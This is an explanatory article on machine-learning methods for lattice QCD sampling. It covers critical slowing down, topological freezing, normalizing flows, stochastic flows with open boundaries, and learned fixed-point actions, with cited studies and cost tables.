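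This happens because the algorithm changes the field a little at a time, while the structures that matter have a fixed physical size. A structure 1 fm across covers 10 grid spacings of 0.1 fm, or 20 of 0.05 fm. Small random changes spread through the field like a person stepping in random directions, who needs about 100 steps to get 10 paces away and about 400 to get 20 paces away. The number of updates therefore grows as the square of the number of grid spacings across the structure, which gives z = 2.

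HMC can do better than this because the links keep moving in one direction during each update. For particles that do not interact, z falls to about 1 if physicists lengthen the simulated motion as the grid gets finer. However, the forces in HMC differ greatly between short and long waves in the gluon field. The time step has to be small enough for the fast, short waves, so the long waves hardly move in each step.

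Kanwar and colleagues emphasize that the slowdown comes from the algorithms, not from the physical quantities. The Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, is good evidence for this. Simulating it by flipping its tiny magnets one at a time is very slow near the temperature where the magnetism disappears, but algorithms that flip whole clusters at once largely avoid the problem. Nobody has found an equally good way to make large changes to the gluon field of QCD, and many physicists hope that neural networks can learn one.

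### Topological freezing

Small changes to the gluon field are especially unlikely to alter its topological charge, Q. In continuous space, Q is a whole number that counts, roughly, how many times the field winds around itself. Similarly, someone can slide or stretch a loop of string around a tall post, but they can't change the number of turns without cutting it.

A field on a grid is more like a ring of separate beads around the post. If the gaps are wide, the post can slip through one, changing the number of turns. This becomes harder with more beads and narrower gaps. In the simulation, the field has to pass through very unlikely configurations to get from one value of Q to another. *Parallel Tempered Metadynamics* (Eichhorn, Fuwa and colleagues, 2025) describes these configurations as barriers of high action, which grow as the spacing shrinks and would be infinitely high in continuous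 space. Once the barriers are high enough, HMC stays at one value of Q for the whole run, which physicists call topological freezing.

Schaefer and colleagues measured the effect in pure gauge theory, in a box 2.2 fm across. The table compares the autocorrelation times of the squared charge, Q², and the average plaquette of the smoothed field. The times are in units of HMC's simulated time, adjusted for the share of links that each update moved.

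| Grid spacing | Smoothed plaquette | Squared topological charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.140 fm | 30 | 6 |
| 0.093 fm | 32 | 33 |
| 0.070 fm | 42 | 178 |
| 0.047 fm | 55 | 2,453 |

On the coarsest grid the charge changes faster than the plaquette, but on the finest it is more than 40 times slower. The measured z was about 5 for the squared charge, but only 0.5 to 1 for Wilson loops, which are products of link matrices around larger closed paths. The exponent of 5 is approximate because the last entry in the table has an uncertainty of about 40 percent, even though the run lasted more than 700,000 units. The data also fit an exponential increase equally well.

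Eichhorn and colleagues later found similar exponents in pure gauge theory, about 5 for the squared charge and 1 to 2 for Wilson loops. They compared HMC with algorithms that update one link at a time and found that the autocorrelation times differed by up to about a factor of ten but grew at much the same rate. Choosing a better algorithm of the existing kind therefore makes simulations faster but does little to slow that growth.

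Quark pairs make the charge move faster, at least on moderately fine grids. At a spacing of about 0.07 fm, Schaefer and colleagues found an autocorrelation time of about 10 for the squared charge in QCD with two kinds of quark, compared with 137 in pure gauge theory. They had no real explanation for the difference. The charge still freezes on finer grids. *Precision renormalisation and improvement of Nf=3 lattice QCD with Wilson fermions* (2026), which uses three kinds of quark, puts the onset of freezing at around 0.05 fm.

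*Parallel Tempered Metadynamics for full QCD* (Eichhorn, Fuwa and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. At a lattice spacing of about 0.037 fm, the topological charge stayed at zero for all 9,900 updates of a standard variant of HMC. The barriers had a height of roughly 10, which makes a field at the top about 20,000 times less likely than one at the bottom.

Bonanno, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling flow-based approaches for topology sampling in SU(3) gauge theory* that freezing can bias any average, including particle masses. It is therefore a problem even for the many studies that don't set out to measure the charge itself. In the frozen simulation by Eichhorn and colleagues, for example, the average for the smoothed plaquette differed from the result of an unfrozen simulation by only about 0.001 percent, but this was almost ten times the statistical error. The error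 bar was far too small, and the plaquette data alone would not necessarily have shown this.

This test exaggerates the danger for typical calculations, because it used a version of the action chosen to make freezing worse and a box less than 1 fm across. The bias may be much smaller in larger boxes and with other actions. Schaefer and colleagues found that the mass of a particle made of charm quarks had an autocorrelation time of about 15 at a spacing of 0.068 fm, compared with about 200 for the squared charge. They estimated that about half of the 15 came from the same slow changes that affect the charge, so those changes did influence the mass, but only weakly.

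### What a finer grid costs

Halving the grid spacing in a box of fixed size doubles the number of points in each of the four directions. The grid then has 16 times as many points, and each update takes at least 16 times as much computation. If z is 2, the computer also needs four times as many updates for each independent sample, so the total computation rises at least 64-fold. If z is 5, it needs 32 times as many updates, and the total rises at least 512-fold.

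HMC also needs smaller time steps on a finer grid to keep its acceptance rate up. Schaefer and colleagues allow another factor of two for this when the spacing halves, and the last column of the table includes that factor.

| Exponent z | Increase in updates per sample | Increase in total cost | Increase with smaller time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no slowdown) | 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 64 |
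| 2 | 4 | 64 | 128 |
| 5 | 32 | 512 | 1,024 |

Eliminating critical slowing down would still leave the increase in the first row, because the computer would still have to handle the additional points. For z = 5, it would reduce the ratio of the finer grid's computation to the coarser grid's by a factor of 32.

A group that wants only particle masses may be less affected by z = 5, because the autocorrelation times of those masses grow more slowly as the grid gets finer. The run only has to be long enough to sample the charge properly, which Schaefer and colleagues put at a few times the charge's autocorrelation time. In their pure gauge simulations at 0.047 fm, that would be around 10,000 units of simulated time. At half that spacing, an exponent of 5 would raise it to more than 300,000. The two runs with quarks that they called rather long had about 16,000 units each. Quarks shorten the autocorrelation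 time, so the comparison is rough, but it explains why groups have often avoided the finest grids. Newer methods that don't use neural networks have reached about 0.02 fm without freezing, according to *Unfreezing topology using out-of-equilibrium replica exchanges* (2026).

The benefit of faster sampling also depends on how much of the computer's time sampling takes. If measurement takes little time, making sampling A times faster reduces the statistical error by a factor of √A. But Lawrence points out that measurement typically takes at least as long as sampling, because it requires computing many quark propagators. If sampling and measurement each take half the computer's time, even instant sampling would only double the number of configurations a group could measure, shrinking its error bars by 29 percent. The gain would be larger on very fine grids, where critical slowing down makes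 sampling take up most of the time.

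## Neural networks that generate gluon fields

A neural network could avoid HMC's slowdown by generating each configuration from scratch instead of modifying the last one. Physicists have mostly tried this with normalizing flows, which turn random numbers that are easy to draw into fields that approximately follow the probabilities of QCD. The configurations do not depend on one another, so many processors could generate them at the same time.

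### Turning random numbers into fields

A flow consists of a starting distribution and an invertible function f. For gluon fields, the simplest way to sample a starting field is to choose every link matrix uniformly at random. This takes very little computing and gives a completely disordered field, V. The function then turns V into a more realistic field, U = f(V).

To correct the flow's mistakes later, physicists need to know how likely it was to produce U. Suppose a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and doubles it. The results spread over an interval twice as long, so their probability density falls by half. A more complicated function lowers the density wherever it stretches the interval and raises it wherever it squeezes. With many variables, the stretching factor is the determinant of the Jacobian, J, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes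 slightly. The density of the flow's output is

q(U) = r(V) / |det J(V)|

where r(V) is the density of the starting distribution.

Lawrence points out that, for an arbitrary function, the work of calculating this determinant grows almost as steeply as for the quark determinant. Flows therefore use special functions whose determinants are easy to calculate.

The usual choice is a stack of coupling layers. Each layer changes only some of the variables, the "active" ones, and leaves the others "frozen". Albergo, Kanwar and Shanahan (2019), in *Flow-based generative models for Markov chain Monte Carlo in lattice field theory*, used this method for a simple theory with one number, φ, at each grid point. They divided the points like the squares of a checkerboard. In each layer, neural networks read the frozen half and calculated a scale s and a shift t for every active point:

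φ′ = φ exp(s) + t

The computer can undo this step exactly. The frozen numbers have not changed, so the networks give the same s and t again, and the computer subtracts t and divides by exp(s). The networks do not have to be invertible, so they can be as complicated as the programmer likes. The determinant is also simple, because it is the product of the factors exp(s) at the active points.

The next layer swaps the roles of the two halves. After enough layers, every variable has changed many times based on its neighbors, and the determinant for the whole flow is the product of the layers' determinants. For gluon fields, each layer changes the active links based on the frozen ones. In *Sampling using SU(N) gauge equivariant flows*, Boyda, Kanwar and colleagues (2020) used 48 layers, arranged so that each set of eight updated every link.

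### Training a flow

Training makes the flow's density q(U) as close as possible to the true one, p(U) = exp(−S(U))/Z. The standard score for the difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q‖p) = ∫ DU q(U) [log q(U) − log p(U)]

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Nobody knows Z in advance, but it only adds a constant to the score, so it does not affect which weights are best. In practice, the computer generates a batch of fields with the flow and adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

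log q(U) + S(U)

The action S(U) is lowest for smooth fields, so a flow trained to minimize S(U) alone would produce the smoothest field every time. The term log q(U) counteracts this because it is large when the flow concentrates its samples in a small region of field space.

Training this way needs no existing ensemble, but the average covers only fields that the flow produces, so training may barely penalize a flow that misses an entire class of important fields. *Sector-Resolved Flow Sampling for Topologically Frozen Lattice Gauge Theories* (Singha, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a particular problem for topology, since a flow can generate nearly all its fields with the same topological charge. Physicists can also train on samples from HMC, but these include the missing fields only if HMC itself is not frozen.

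### Building in gauge symmetry

The three colors of a quark are like the axes of a map that anyone may rotate. Physicists can even choose different color axes at every grid point, as long as they adjust the links to match. For a link from point x to point y, the adjustment is

U → Ω(x) U Ω†(y)

where Ω(x) is the rotation at x and Ω†(y) is the inverse of the rotation at y. The action stays the same, so QCD gives both versions of the field the same probability. Physicists call this gauge symmetry, and theories that have it gauge theories.

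The rotation at each grid point takes eight numbers to describe, and the point's four links take 32, so a quarter of the numbers describing a gluon field depend only on the choice of axes. On a grid of 64³×128 points, about 270 million numbers have no physical meaning. A flow without built-in symmetry would have to learn during training that these numbers don't matter.

Kanwar, Albergo and colleagues (2020), in *Equivariant flow-based sampling for lattice gauge theory*, avoided this by designing layers that respect the symmetry exactly. Boyda and colleagues extended the design to the matrices of QCD. Each layer works in three steps:

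1. The computer multiplies an active link by frozen links that lead back to its starting point, forming a closed loop, such as a plaquette.
2. It changes the eigenvalues of the loop's matrix, which are numbers that do not depend on the color axes. A neural network determines the change from nearby frozen loops, again using only numbers that do not depend on the axes.
3. It calculates the new active link that would produce the new loop.

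Rotating the axes before applying such a layer has the same effect as rotating them afterward, a property called equivariance. Uniformly random links have no preferred axes, so a flow that starts from them and uses only equivariant layers gives every rotated version of a field exactly the same density.

Lawrence notes that a flow can give correct results without the symmetry built in, because the correction for the flow's mistakes also restores the symmetry. But building it in makes a large practical difference. When Kanwar, Albergo and colleagues left it out, networks of similar size failed to learn the distribution at all. Elsewhere in AI, by contrast, programmers often gain little by building in symmetries and do better with larger networks and more training. In their 2026 review, Kanwar and colleagues describe the evidence from lattice theory as strong but anecdotal.

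### Correcting the network's mistakes

A trained flow is never perfect, so physicists give each sample a weight that compares its true probability with the flow's:

w(U) = exp(−S(U)) / q(U)

Fields that the flow produces too rarely get large weights, and those it produces too often get small ones. One way to correct the results, reweighting, is to replace the plain average with a weighted one:

⟨O⟩ ≈ Σ wᵢ O(Uᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

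The unknown Z cancels, because it would multiply every weight by the same factor. The price of reweighting is that samples with small weights contribute little. The effective sample size (ESS) measures the loss:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / (N Σ wᵢ²)

Suppose four samples have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The weights add up to 4 and their squares to 6, so the ESS is 4²/(4×6), or about 0.67. The four samples are worth about 2.7 independent ones. Equal weights would give an ESS of 1, and if a single sample had all the weight, the ESS would be 0.25.

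The alternative is an accept-reject step like the one in HMC. The flow proposes a new field U′, and the computer accepts it with probability min(1, w(U′)/w(U)), where U is the current field. If the current field has a weight of 2, a proposal with a weight of 1 has a 50 percent chance of being accepted. The proposals are independent, so successive samples are correlated only because each rejection repeats the current field. A field with an unusually large weight can still repeat many times before the computer accepts a new one.

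The choice between reweighting and the accept-reject method depends on how much computing time each measurement takes. Reweighting requires measurements on every sample, including those that barely affect the result. According to Boyda and colleagues, the accept-reject method avoids most of this wasted computation because the computer measures each accepted field only once, however often the chain repeats it.

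Both methods are exact as long as the flow gives every possible field some probability. *Machine Learning and Variational Algorithms for Lattice Field Theory* (2021) explains that a poor flow makes the calculation less efficient but not incorrect. However, this guarantee applies to very long runs. For example, a flow could sample fields with zero topological charge perfectly and almost never produce any others. In a short run, all the weights would be equal and the measured ESS would be 1, but the average of the squared charge would be wrong. Since a high ESS is not enough to show that results are correct, physicists also compare them with exact solutions or with HMC.

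The review by Kanwar and colleagues describes three general routes to exactness:

- **Tune an existing algorithm.** A neural network or a training procedure can choose the settings of a multigrid solver, for example. Bad settings make the solver slower, but it still finds the right solution.
- **Transform the problem.** Physicists can run HMC on the disordered field V instead of U, with an action that includes the Jacobian, then apply the flow to the results. HMC's own test keeps this exact. The physicist Martin Lüscher proposed such a map without neural networks, but it relies on a series that converges too poorly for many lattice spacings.
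- **Solve a related problem and correct the answer.** Generating fields directly with a flow, then reweighting them or using an accept-reject step, belongs here.

### Why large grids are difficult

Small errors in a flow compound over a large grid. Doubling the length of a four-dimensional grid in every direction gives 16 blocks of the original size. Suppose the ESS is 0.9 for one block and the blocks are independent. The weight of the whole field is the product of the blocks' weights, so the ESS falls to 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19.

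The next table extends this calculation to larger grids, starting from blocks of 4⁴ points.

| Grid | Number of blocks | ESS if each block has 0.9 | ESS if each block has 0.99 | ESS if each block has 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁴ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 8⁴ | 16 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 16⁴ | 256 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 64³×128 | 131,072 | practically 0 | practically 0 | about 10⁻⁵⁷ |

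An ESS of 0.5 on the largest grid would require an ESS of about 0.999995 in each block. These numbers are only a rough guide, because neighboring blocks of a real gluon field are not independent. But they show why a flow that works well on a small grid can be useless on a large one, even if its local accuracy stays the same.

### From two dimensions to QCD

The 2019 study used two-dimensional grids of 6×6 to 14×14 points. Albergo, Kanwar and Shanahan trained flows until the computer accepted 50 or 70 percent of the proposals. At a fixed acceptance rate, the autocorrelation time stayed roughly constant as the grid grew. For HMC and a method that updates one point at a time, the autocorrelation time grew with an exponent z of roughly 0.3 to 2, depending on the quantity measured.

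This result was promising, but it resulted partly from the design, because Albergo and colleagues trained each flow until it reached the chosen acceptance rate. They acknowledged that this had in effect moved the difficulty of critical slowing down into the training. The largest grid took about ten times as many rounds of training as the smallest.

In 2020, Kanwar and colleagues studied a theory with topological charge, a two-dimensional version of electromagnetism called U(1) gauge theory, in which each link is an angle. They used a 16×16 grid. At the finest setting, the autocorrelation time of the charge was about 15,000 updates for HMC and 10 for the flow. One update took about the same computing time in both methods, so the flow was about 1,500 times more efficient for this quantity, not counting training. HMC was more precise for local quantities such as the average plaquette. They suggested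 combining the two methods to use the strengths of each.

Later that year, Boyda and colleagues used the SU(3) matrices of QCD, still in two dimensions and without quarks. On a 16×16 grid, the ESS was 88 percent at β = 4, 75 percent at β = 5 and 48 percent at β = 6. A larger β means a finer grid, so performance fell as the grid became finer, and finer grids matter most. Lawrence compares the 48 percent, from a flow with about a million trained weights, with 70 percent from a later flow with only 420, whose form came from Lüscher's work. Two-dimensional gauge theory has an exact solution, so the right form may be easier to guess there than in QCD.

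Abbott, Albergo and colleagues ran the first test in QCD itself in *Sampling QCD field configurations with gauge-equivariant flow models* (2022). They included two kinds of quark and trained one flow for the gluon field and another for the pseudofermion field, which stands in for the quark determinant. The ESS was about 0.1, compared with less than 0.0001 when they reweighted completely random links. They generated 65,000 configurations, equivalent to about 6,500 independent ones, and the results agreed with HMC for the plaquette, the topological charge and a correlation function of the pion.

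The test showed that all the pieces could work together, but it was very far from a realistic calculation. The grid had only 4⁴ = 256 points and a very coarse spacing (β = 1). A 64³×128 grid has 131,072 times as many points. *Normalizing flows for lattice gauge theory in arbitrary space-time dimension* (Abbott, Albergo and colleagues, 2023) later adapted the layers to grids with more dimensions and tested them on SU(3) gauge theory in four dimensions.

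Better layers have since raised the ESS. In *Progress in Normalizing Flows for 4d Gauge Theories*, Abbott, Boyda and colleagues (2025) let training choose which combination of loops each layer changes. Earlier flows used a fixed shape, such as a plaquette. In pure gauge theory on a 4⁴ grid at β = 2, the change raised the ESS from 20 percent to almost 80 percent. By the rule for independent blocks, however, 80 percent would still drop to about 3 percent on an 8⁴ grid.

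The same report includes a rare test on a larger grid, though for an easier task. The flow turns samples of QCD into samples of a very slightly altered theory, which helps physicists reduce noise in measurements. The team trained a flow for the gluon field on a 4⁴ grid, where its ESS was 99.7 percent, then applied it to a 12³×24 grid, which has 162 times as many points. The rule for independent blocks predicts an ESS of 0.997¹⁶², or 61 percent. The measured ESS was 53 percent, and a second flow for the pseudofermions raised it to 58 percent. The rule works quite well here, and the small gap may come from random noise in the estimate of the quark determinant.

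Without the flow, the ESS was already 94 percent on the small grid, because the two theories were so similar, but below 0.1 percent on the larger grid. An improvement that seems minor on a small grid can therefore determine whether the method works on a larger one. A flow that starts from random links, rather than from a theory close to the target, has to make a much larger change and is unlikely to reach 99.7 percent as easily.

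### Frozen topology in 2026

In September 2026, Singha and colleagues took another approach to topological charge by training a flow to generate only fields with zero charge. To obtain a field with charge Q, they added the same angle, 2πQ divided by the number of plaquettes, to every plaquette. They calculated how often each charge should occur from the average weight of its samples. This avoids the main weakness of reverse Kullback–Leibler training, because the flow no longer has to learn to generate fields with every charge.

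They tested the method in two-dimensional U(1) gauge theory, on grids of up to 32×32 points. It reproduced the exact distribution of the charge in cases where HMC was frozen, and its ESS was orders of magnitude higher than those of earlier flows. In one series of tests, with the grid getting finer in a box of fixed size, the ESS was as follows:

| Grid | ESS | Error in the average squared charge |
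|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 0.67 | −0.1% |
| 12×12 | 0.82 | +0.2% |
| 16×16 | 0.84 | −0.9% |
| 20×20 | 0.70 | −0.8% |
| 24×24 | 0.51 | +0.8% |

HMC combined with the same shift of the plaquettes did about as well as the new method in the main comparison, up to the largest grid, so neural networks were not essential for every part of this success. The new method had a clear advantage only when fields with nonzero charge were so rare that the computer hardly ever accepted a shift.

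The method does not yet apply to QCD. According to Singha and colleagues, physicists would first have to find an equivalent shift for SU(3) matrices. They would also need a way to generate plaquettes directly in four dimensions, where the plaquettes must satisfy many more constraints.

*Flow-Based Global Proposals for Monte Carlo Sampling in SU(2) Lattice Gauge Theory* (2026) also tests mixing flows with ordinary updates, using an 8×8 grid in two-dimensional SU(2) gauge theory, which has two colors instead of three. It reports that the flow helped most when used infrequently, together with relatively large local updates. The grid is too small for the result to show much about QCD, but it suggests that flows may be more useful as an addition to existing algorithms than as a replacement.

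### When training pays off

HMC needs a warm-up period, after which each independent sample takes a certain amount of computing. A flow needs training, which usually takes longer than the warm-up, but each sample may then be cheaper. If C stands for computing time, the two methods break even at

N* = (C_training − C_warm-up) / (C_HMC − C_flow)

where C_HMC and C_flow are the times per independent sample. The flow wins only if physicists need more than N* samples. A low ESS raises C_flow, because the computer has to generate about 1/ESS fields for each independent one. If C_flow exceeds C_HMC, no number of samples will pay for the training.

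The 2025 progress report gives actual computing times for the noise-reduction task. With the standard method, generating a configuration and measuring it each took 0.17 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), or 0.34 in total. The flow required a second measurement and 0.05 GPU-hours of other work, bringing the total to 0.56, but it reached the same precision with five to ten times fewer configurations. Abbott and colleagues put the training at 4,608 GPU-hours and the break-even point at about 4,000 configurations.

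That estimate is conservative because it is based on the fivefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would lower the break-even point to about 1,600. The training figure may also be too high, since 16 processors running for eight days, as the report describes, would use 3,072 GPU-hours. Even with the higher training figure, the flow took about 10,200 GPU-hours for the team's 10,000 configurations. The standard method would have needed 17,000 to 34,000 GPU-hours for the same precision. The flow therefore saved 40 to 70 percent of the GPU-hours, much less than the reduction in configurations alone would suggest.

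No such favorable result exists for generating full QCD configurations from random links. In 2022, Abbott, Albergo and colleagues thought that only experiments could settle whether flows would beat HMC in large calculations. *Aspects of scaling and scalability for flow-based sampling of lattice QCD* (2022) explains why small tests are a poor guide. For HMC, physicists can often predict from smaller runs how much computation a large run will need. A flow's performance also depends on the design of its layers and the amount of training, and the best choices may change with the grid.

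Physicists have several ways to reduce the computation needed for training or spread it over more uses. They can train on a small grid first, because the layers respond mainly to nearby links and the same weights work on a larger grid. When Boyda and colleagues moved a flow from an 8×8 grid to a 16×16 grid, it needed almost no further training. Physicists can also reuse a flow as the starting point for a slightly different lattice spacing or quark mass, or train one flow for a whole range of values. Both approaches could suit lattice QCD well, since every continuum limit requires ensembles at several spacings.

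### Use in large calculations

According to the review by Kanwar and colleagues, no exact machine-learning method was the default in large, state-of-the-art lattice calculations as of late 2025. This covers all three routes to exactness, not just flows. The judgment is especially credible because two of the four reviewers, Kanwar and Shanahan, helped invent flow-based sampling for lattice theories and had little reason to understate its progress.

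Software is one obstacle. Most AI researchers write in Python and use standard toolkits such as PyTorch, while lattice physicists use specialized programs that they have adapted to supercomputers over decades. A flow for a large grid would have to run across thousands of processors, exchange data between them efficiently and work with the existing lattice programs. Standard AI software does not support these requirements for networks with built-in gauge symmetry.

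Wenger (2026), in *Machine learning for four-dimensional SU(3) lattice gauge theories*, concludes that combining four dimensions, large volumes and fine lattice spacings has proved "very challenging". He adds that progress in this direction has "somewhat slowed down" and that recent work with flows has shifted to other uses. He also warns that methods that succeed in two dimensions often do not transfer easily to four.

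Later papers show no sign of a breakthrough in generating full QCD fields this way. In November 2026, *Generalizable Equivariant Diffusion Models for Non-Abelian Lattice Gauge Theory* still cited the 2022 test as the example of flows in four-dimensional QCD, and noted its small volume and coarse grid. Hybrid methods have made more progress. In *Ergodic topology sampling toward the continuum with Stochastic Normalizing Flows* (2026), Bonanno, Bulgarelli and colleagues reduced topological freezing in pure SU(3) gauge theory by combining flow layers with ordinary updates, at spacings as fine as 0.03 fm.

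The Genesis team's plans fit this shift. The MIT slides describe flows as the most promising method against critical slowing down, but their only example of a first-year goal for MIT is to use flows for more precise measurements. That goal is more realistic for a three-year grant than replacing HMC, but achieving it would not by itself solve critical slowing down.

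## Other ways around the slowdown

In their March slides, Detmold and Shanahan call normalizing flows the most promising remedy for critical slowing down. However, two other methods for generating gluon fields have reached much larger grids in four-dimensional SU(3) theory. Stochastic normalizing flows, which mix learned maps with ordinary updates, have run on grids of up to 50⁴ points, and simulations with learned fixed-point actions have run on grids of up to 18⁴. The 2022 test of ordinary flows in QCD used a 4⁴ grid, but it included quarks, which the larger tests did not.

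### Opening a boundary to free the topology

Physicists usually make the grid periodic, so that the last point in each direction is next to the first. This leaves no edge through which the topological charge can enter or leave. If they cut the grid open along the time direction, the charge can drift through the edge, and the barriers between its values disappear, just as a turn of string can slip off the post once the loop is untied. The autocorrelation time of the squared charge then grows only as about a⁻².

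An open edge also distorts the field near it. Physicists can limit this distortion by opening only a small patch, a cube 0.15 to 0.2 fm across at a single point in time. They multiply β on the links that cross the patch by a number λ, which is 0 when the patch is open and 1 when it is closed.

They still have to turn samples from the open grid into correct samples for the periodic one. Parallel tempering, which needs no neural network, does this by simulating several copies of the grid with different values of λ and letting them swap configurations. Bonanno, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling flow-based approaches for topology sampling in SU(3) gauge theory*, instead close the patch gradually:

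1. The computer runs an ordinary simulation with the patch open and copies a configuration from it at regular intervals.
2. It raises λ from 0 to 1 in n small steps on each copy, updating the whole grid once after each step.
3. It measures the physical quantities on the final configuration, which is periodic, and gives the result a weight.

### Jarzynski's equality

The weight is necessary because the field cannot fully adjust to each new λ before the next step. Every time λ rises, the action of the current configuration changes. The sum of these changes is the work:

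W = Σ [Sᵢ₊₁(Uᵢ) − Sᵢ(Uᵢ)]

In 1997 the physicist Christopher Jarzynski published an equality that holds however fast the change is:

⟨exp(−W)⟩ = exp(−ΔF) = Z/Z₀

The average runs over many repetitions of the process. Z₀ and Z are the normalizing factors for the open and periodic grids, and ΔF is the difference in free energy between them. A closely related formula gives the average of any quantity on the periodic grid:

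⟨O⟩ = ⟨O exp(−W)⟩ / ⟨exp(−W)⟩

This is reweighting with exp(−W) as the weight, so a run that took one unit more work than another counts for only 37 percent as much. If λ rises slowly, W is close to ΔF in every run and the weights are nearly equal. Raising λ faster makes W vary more, until a few runs dominate the average. The average excess of W over ΔF is the dissipated work, like the energy wasted by compressing a gas too fast.

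A stochastic normalizing flow adds machine learning to this method by applying a learned map before each update. The map moves the links in and around the patch toward their likely values at the next λ. It does this by mixing each link with products of neighboring links, in proportions trained to minimize the dissipated work. Adding a term for the map's Jacobian to the formula for W keeps the method exact.

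Bonanno and colleagues trained the maps on a 16⁴ grid with only 8 or 16 steps, then interpolated the results for runs with hundreds of steps on larger grids. Training therefore took little computing time. The maps cut the steps needed for a given effective sample size (ESS) to about a third.

### Scaling toward fine grids

The ESS depends mainly on the number of steps and the size of the patch:

ESS ≈ exp(−kN/n)

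Here N = (L/a)³ is the number of links that cross a patch of width L, and k is a constant. To keep the ESS the same, n must grow as a⁻³, so halving the spacing takes eight times as many steps. An ordinary flow of fixed design cannot be adjusted this way, and its ESS falls exponentially as the grid grows. By the same formula, the work per effective sample, n/ESS, is smallest when n = kN, which gives an ESS of 1/e, or about 0.37.

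The 2025 tests used a 30⁴ grid at β = 6.4 and a 34⁴ grid at β = 6.5, with spacings of about 0.05 and 0.045 fm. The average squared charge agreed with much longer conventional simulations. Wenger mentions a run at β = 6.4 on a 34⁴ grid, but *A scalable flow-based approach to mitigate topological freezing* (Bonanno, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2026) also pairs 34⁴ with β = 6.5.

In October 2026, Bonanno and colleagues extended the tests to five lattice spacings. The last column below shows how many updates are needed for one independent value of the squared charge, calculated from their figures for autocorrelation, ESS and the number of updates.

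| Grid spacing | Grid | Steps to close the patch | ESS | Updates per independent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.052 fm | 30⁴ | 200 | 0.40 | 1,900 |
| 0.045 fm | 34⁴ | 475 | 0.40 | 6,300 |
| 0.039 fm | 38⁴ | 975 | 0.36 | 12,300 |
| 0.034 fm | 44⁴ | 1,600 | 0.34 | 23,200 |
| 0.030 fm | 50⁴ | 1,600 | 0.35 | 39,800 |

The estimated growth is about a⁻³·⁶, compared with roughly a⁻⁷ for the standard algorithm, which here updates one link at a time. The numbers in the table rise faster, by a factor of about 20 from top to bottom rather than the 7 that a⁻³·⁶ would give. The patch was not always the same physical size, and the autocorrelation time was higher on the finest grid, which had fewer samples. The exponent of 3.6 is plausible but not firmly established.

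Bonanno and colleagues argue, largely by extrapolation, that their method needs less computation than the standard algorithm at lattice spacings below about 0.038 fm. At 0.039 fm, their rough measurement for the standard algorithm corresponds to 8,500 updates, with an uncertainty of about half, so the standard algorithm may still have needed less computation there. Extending its a⁻⁷ growth to 0.030 fm gives around 50,000 updates, only slightly more than the new method's 39,800 in the table. The advantage should widen on finer grids. The new method also gives a more trustworthy error bar, because the standard algorithm changes the charge too rarely at these spacings to measure its autocorrelation time well.

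Parallel tempering is a stronger alternative. It also scales well, and Bonanno and four other physicists used it in 2024 in simulations with dynamical quarks, which include the quark determinant. Bonanno's stochastic-flow team did not compare how much computing the two methods need, partly because their memory requirements differ. The team hopes to combine the methods, using learned maps to reduce the number of copies that parallel tempering needs.

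They see no conceptual obstacle to adding quarks to their method. HMC would replace the one-link updates, and only the gluon field would have an open patch. But each of the hundreds of steps would then require an HMC update with quarks, which takes far more computation, so reducing the number of steps further would matter even more.

### Learned fixed-point actions

Physicists can also avoid the slowdown by staying on coarse grids, if they can make the grid errors small enough. Wilson's action is one of many that lead to the same theory in the continuum limit. Averaging groups of links on a very fine grid produces a coarser one. In principle, the coarse grid has an action that gives exactly the same results over long distances, because it includes the effects of all the detail lost in the averaging.

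Nobody knows how to write down this perfect action, but Peter Hasenfratz and Ferenc Niedermayer found a good approximation in 1994, the fixed-point action:

A(V) = minimum over U of [A(U) + T(U, V)]

V is a coarse configuration, U is a finer one, and T is a penalty that grows as the averaged links of U differ more from V. The fixed-point action has no grid errors in the classical theory, which ignores quantum fluctuations, and its grid errors in the quantum theory should be small.

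The action involves infinitely many kinds of loop, so earlier physicists approximated it with a short list of them. Wenger and three colleagues trained a neural network with about 443,000 weights that builds larger loops out of smaller ones and respects gauge symmetry exactly. They solved the minimization numerically for each training configuration, which gave the correct action and its slope for every link. The network's average error in the action was below 0.2 percent, more than ten times smaller than before. HMC needs only the action and its slope, so it can use the network directly.

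HMC samples the learned action exactly, and this action should have the same continuum limit as Wilson's, so the network's mistakes don't require reweighting. A poor network would leave larger grid errors, which physicists would remove by extrapolation as usual.

Holland, Ipp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-learned RG-improved gauge actions and classically perfect gradient flows*, tested the action in pure gauge theory with 15 ensembles, on grids of 10⁴ to 18⁴ points with spacings of 0.082 to 0.151 fm. They mainly measured ratios of length scales defined by smoothing the gluon field. The grid errors in these ratios were below 1 percent at spacings up to 0.14 fm. One ratio, for example, has a continuum value of about 0.958. It was 0.952 at 0.134 fm, an error of 0.6 percent, and 0.939 at 0.151 fm, an error of 2 percent.

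Wenger's April 2026 review adds a test of the energy between a fixed quark and antiquark at different distances, using grid spacings from 0.08 to 0.3 fm. He reports essentially no visible grid errors even at 0.3 fm, several times coarser than in most current calculations.

Autocorrelation times were short, rising from about 7 updates at 0.12 fm to about 20 at 0.08 fm. But each update took around four minutes for an 18⁴ grid on one NVIDIA A100 processor. At that rate, the 68,608 updates of the finest ensemble would take about 4,600 GPU-hours. Holland and colleagues did not compare the computing time with that of standard actions, because the result depends heavily on the quantity being calculated, the target accuracy and the software. Doubling the lattice spacing reduces the number of grid points 16-fold, so even a much slower action could save time overall.

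For full QCD, physicists would also want a fixed-point version of the Dirac matrix. Holland and colleagues propose learning one but have not reported doing so. Coarse grids may be less suitable for heavy quarks.

### HMC in learned coordinates

Lüscher's map, which physicists call a trivializing map, lets HMC run on a simpler field V instead of the gluon field U = f(V). The action for V is

S_eff(V) = S(f(V)) − log |det J(V)|

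A perfect map would make S_eff constant. An imperfect one can still help HMC by making S_eff smoother. Its errors matter less than those of an ordinary flow, because the results need no reweighting.

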